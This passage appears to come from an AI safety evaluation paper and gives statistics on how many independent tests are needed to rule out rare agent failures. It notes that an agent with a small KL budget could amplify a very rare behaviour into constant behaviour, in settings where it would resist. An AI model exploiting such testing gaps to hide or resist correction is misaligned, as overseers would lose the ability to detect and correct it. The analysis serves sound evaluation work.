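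Each model faced about 3,000 tests per collection. Even if a model passed all of them and the tests were independent, its failure rate could still be as high as about one in 1,000. An agent with a KL budget of 10 nats can turn a behaviour that occurs once in 22,000 cases into one that occurs every time. Ruling out a behaviour that rare with the same confidence would take about 66,000 independent tests without a failure, in situations where the agent would have a reason to resist.
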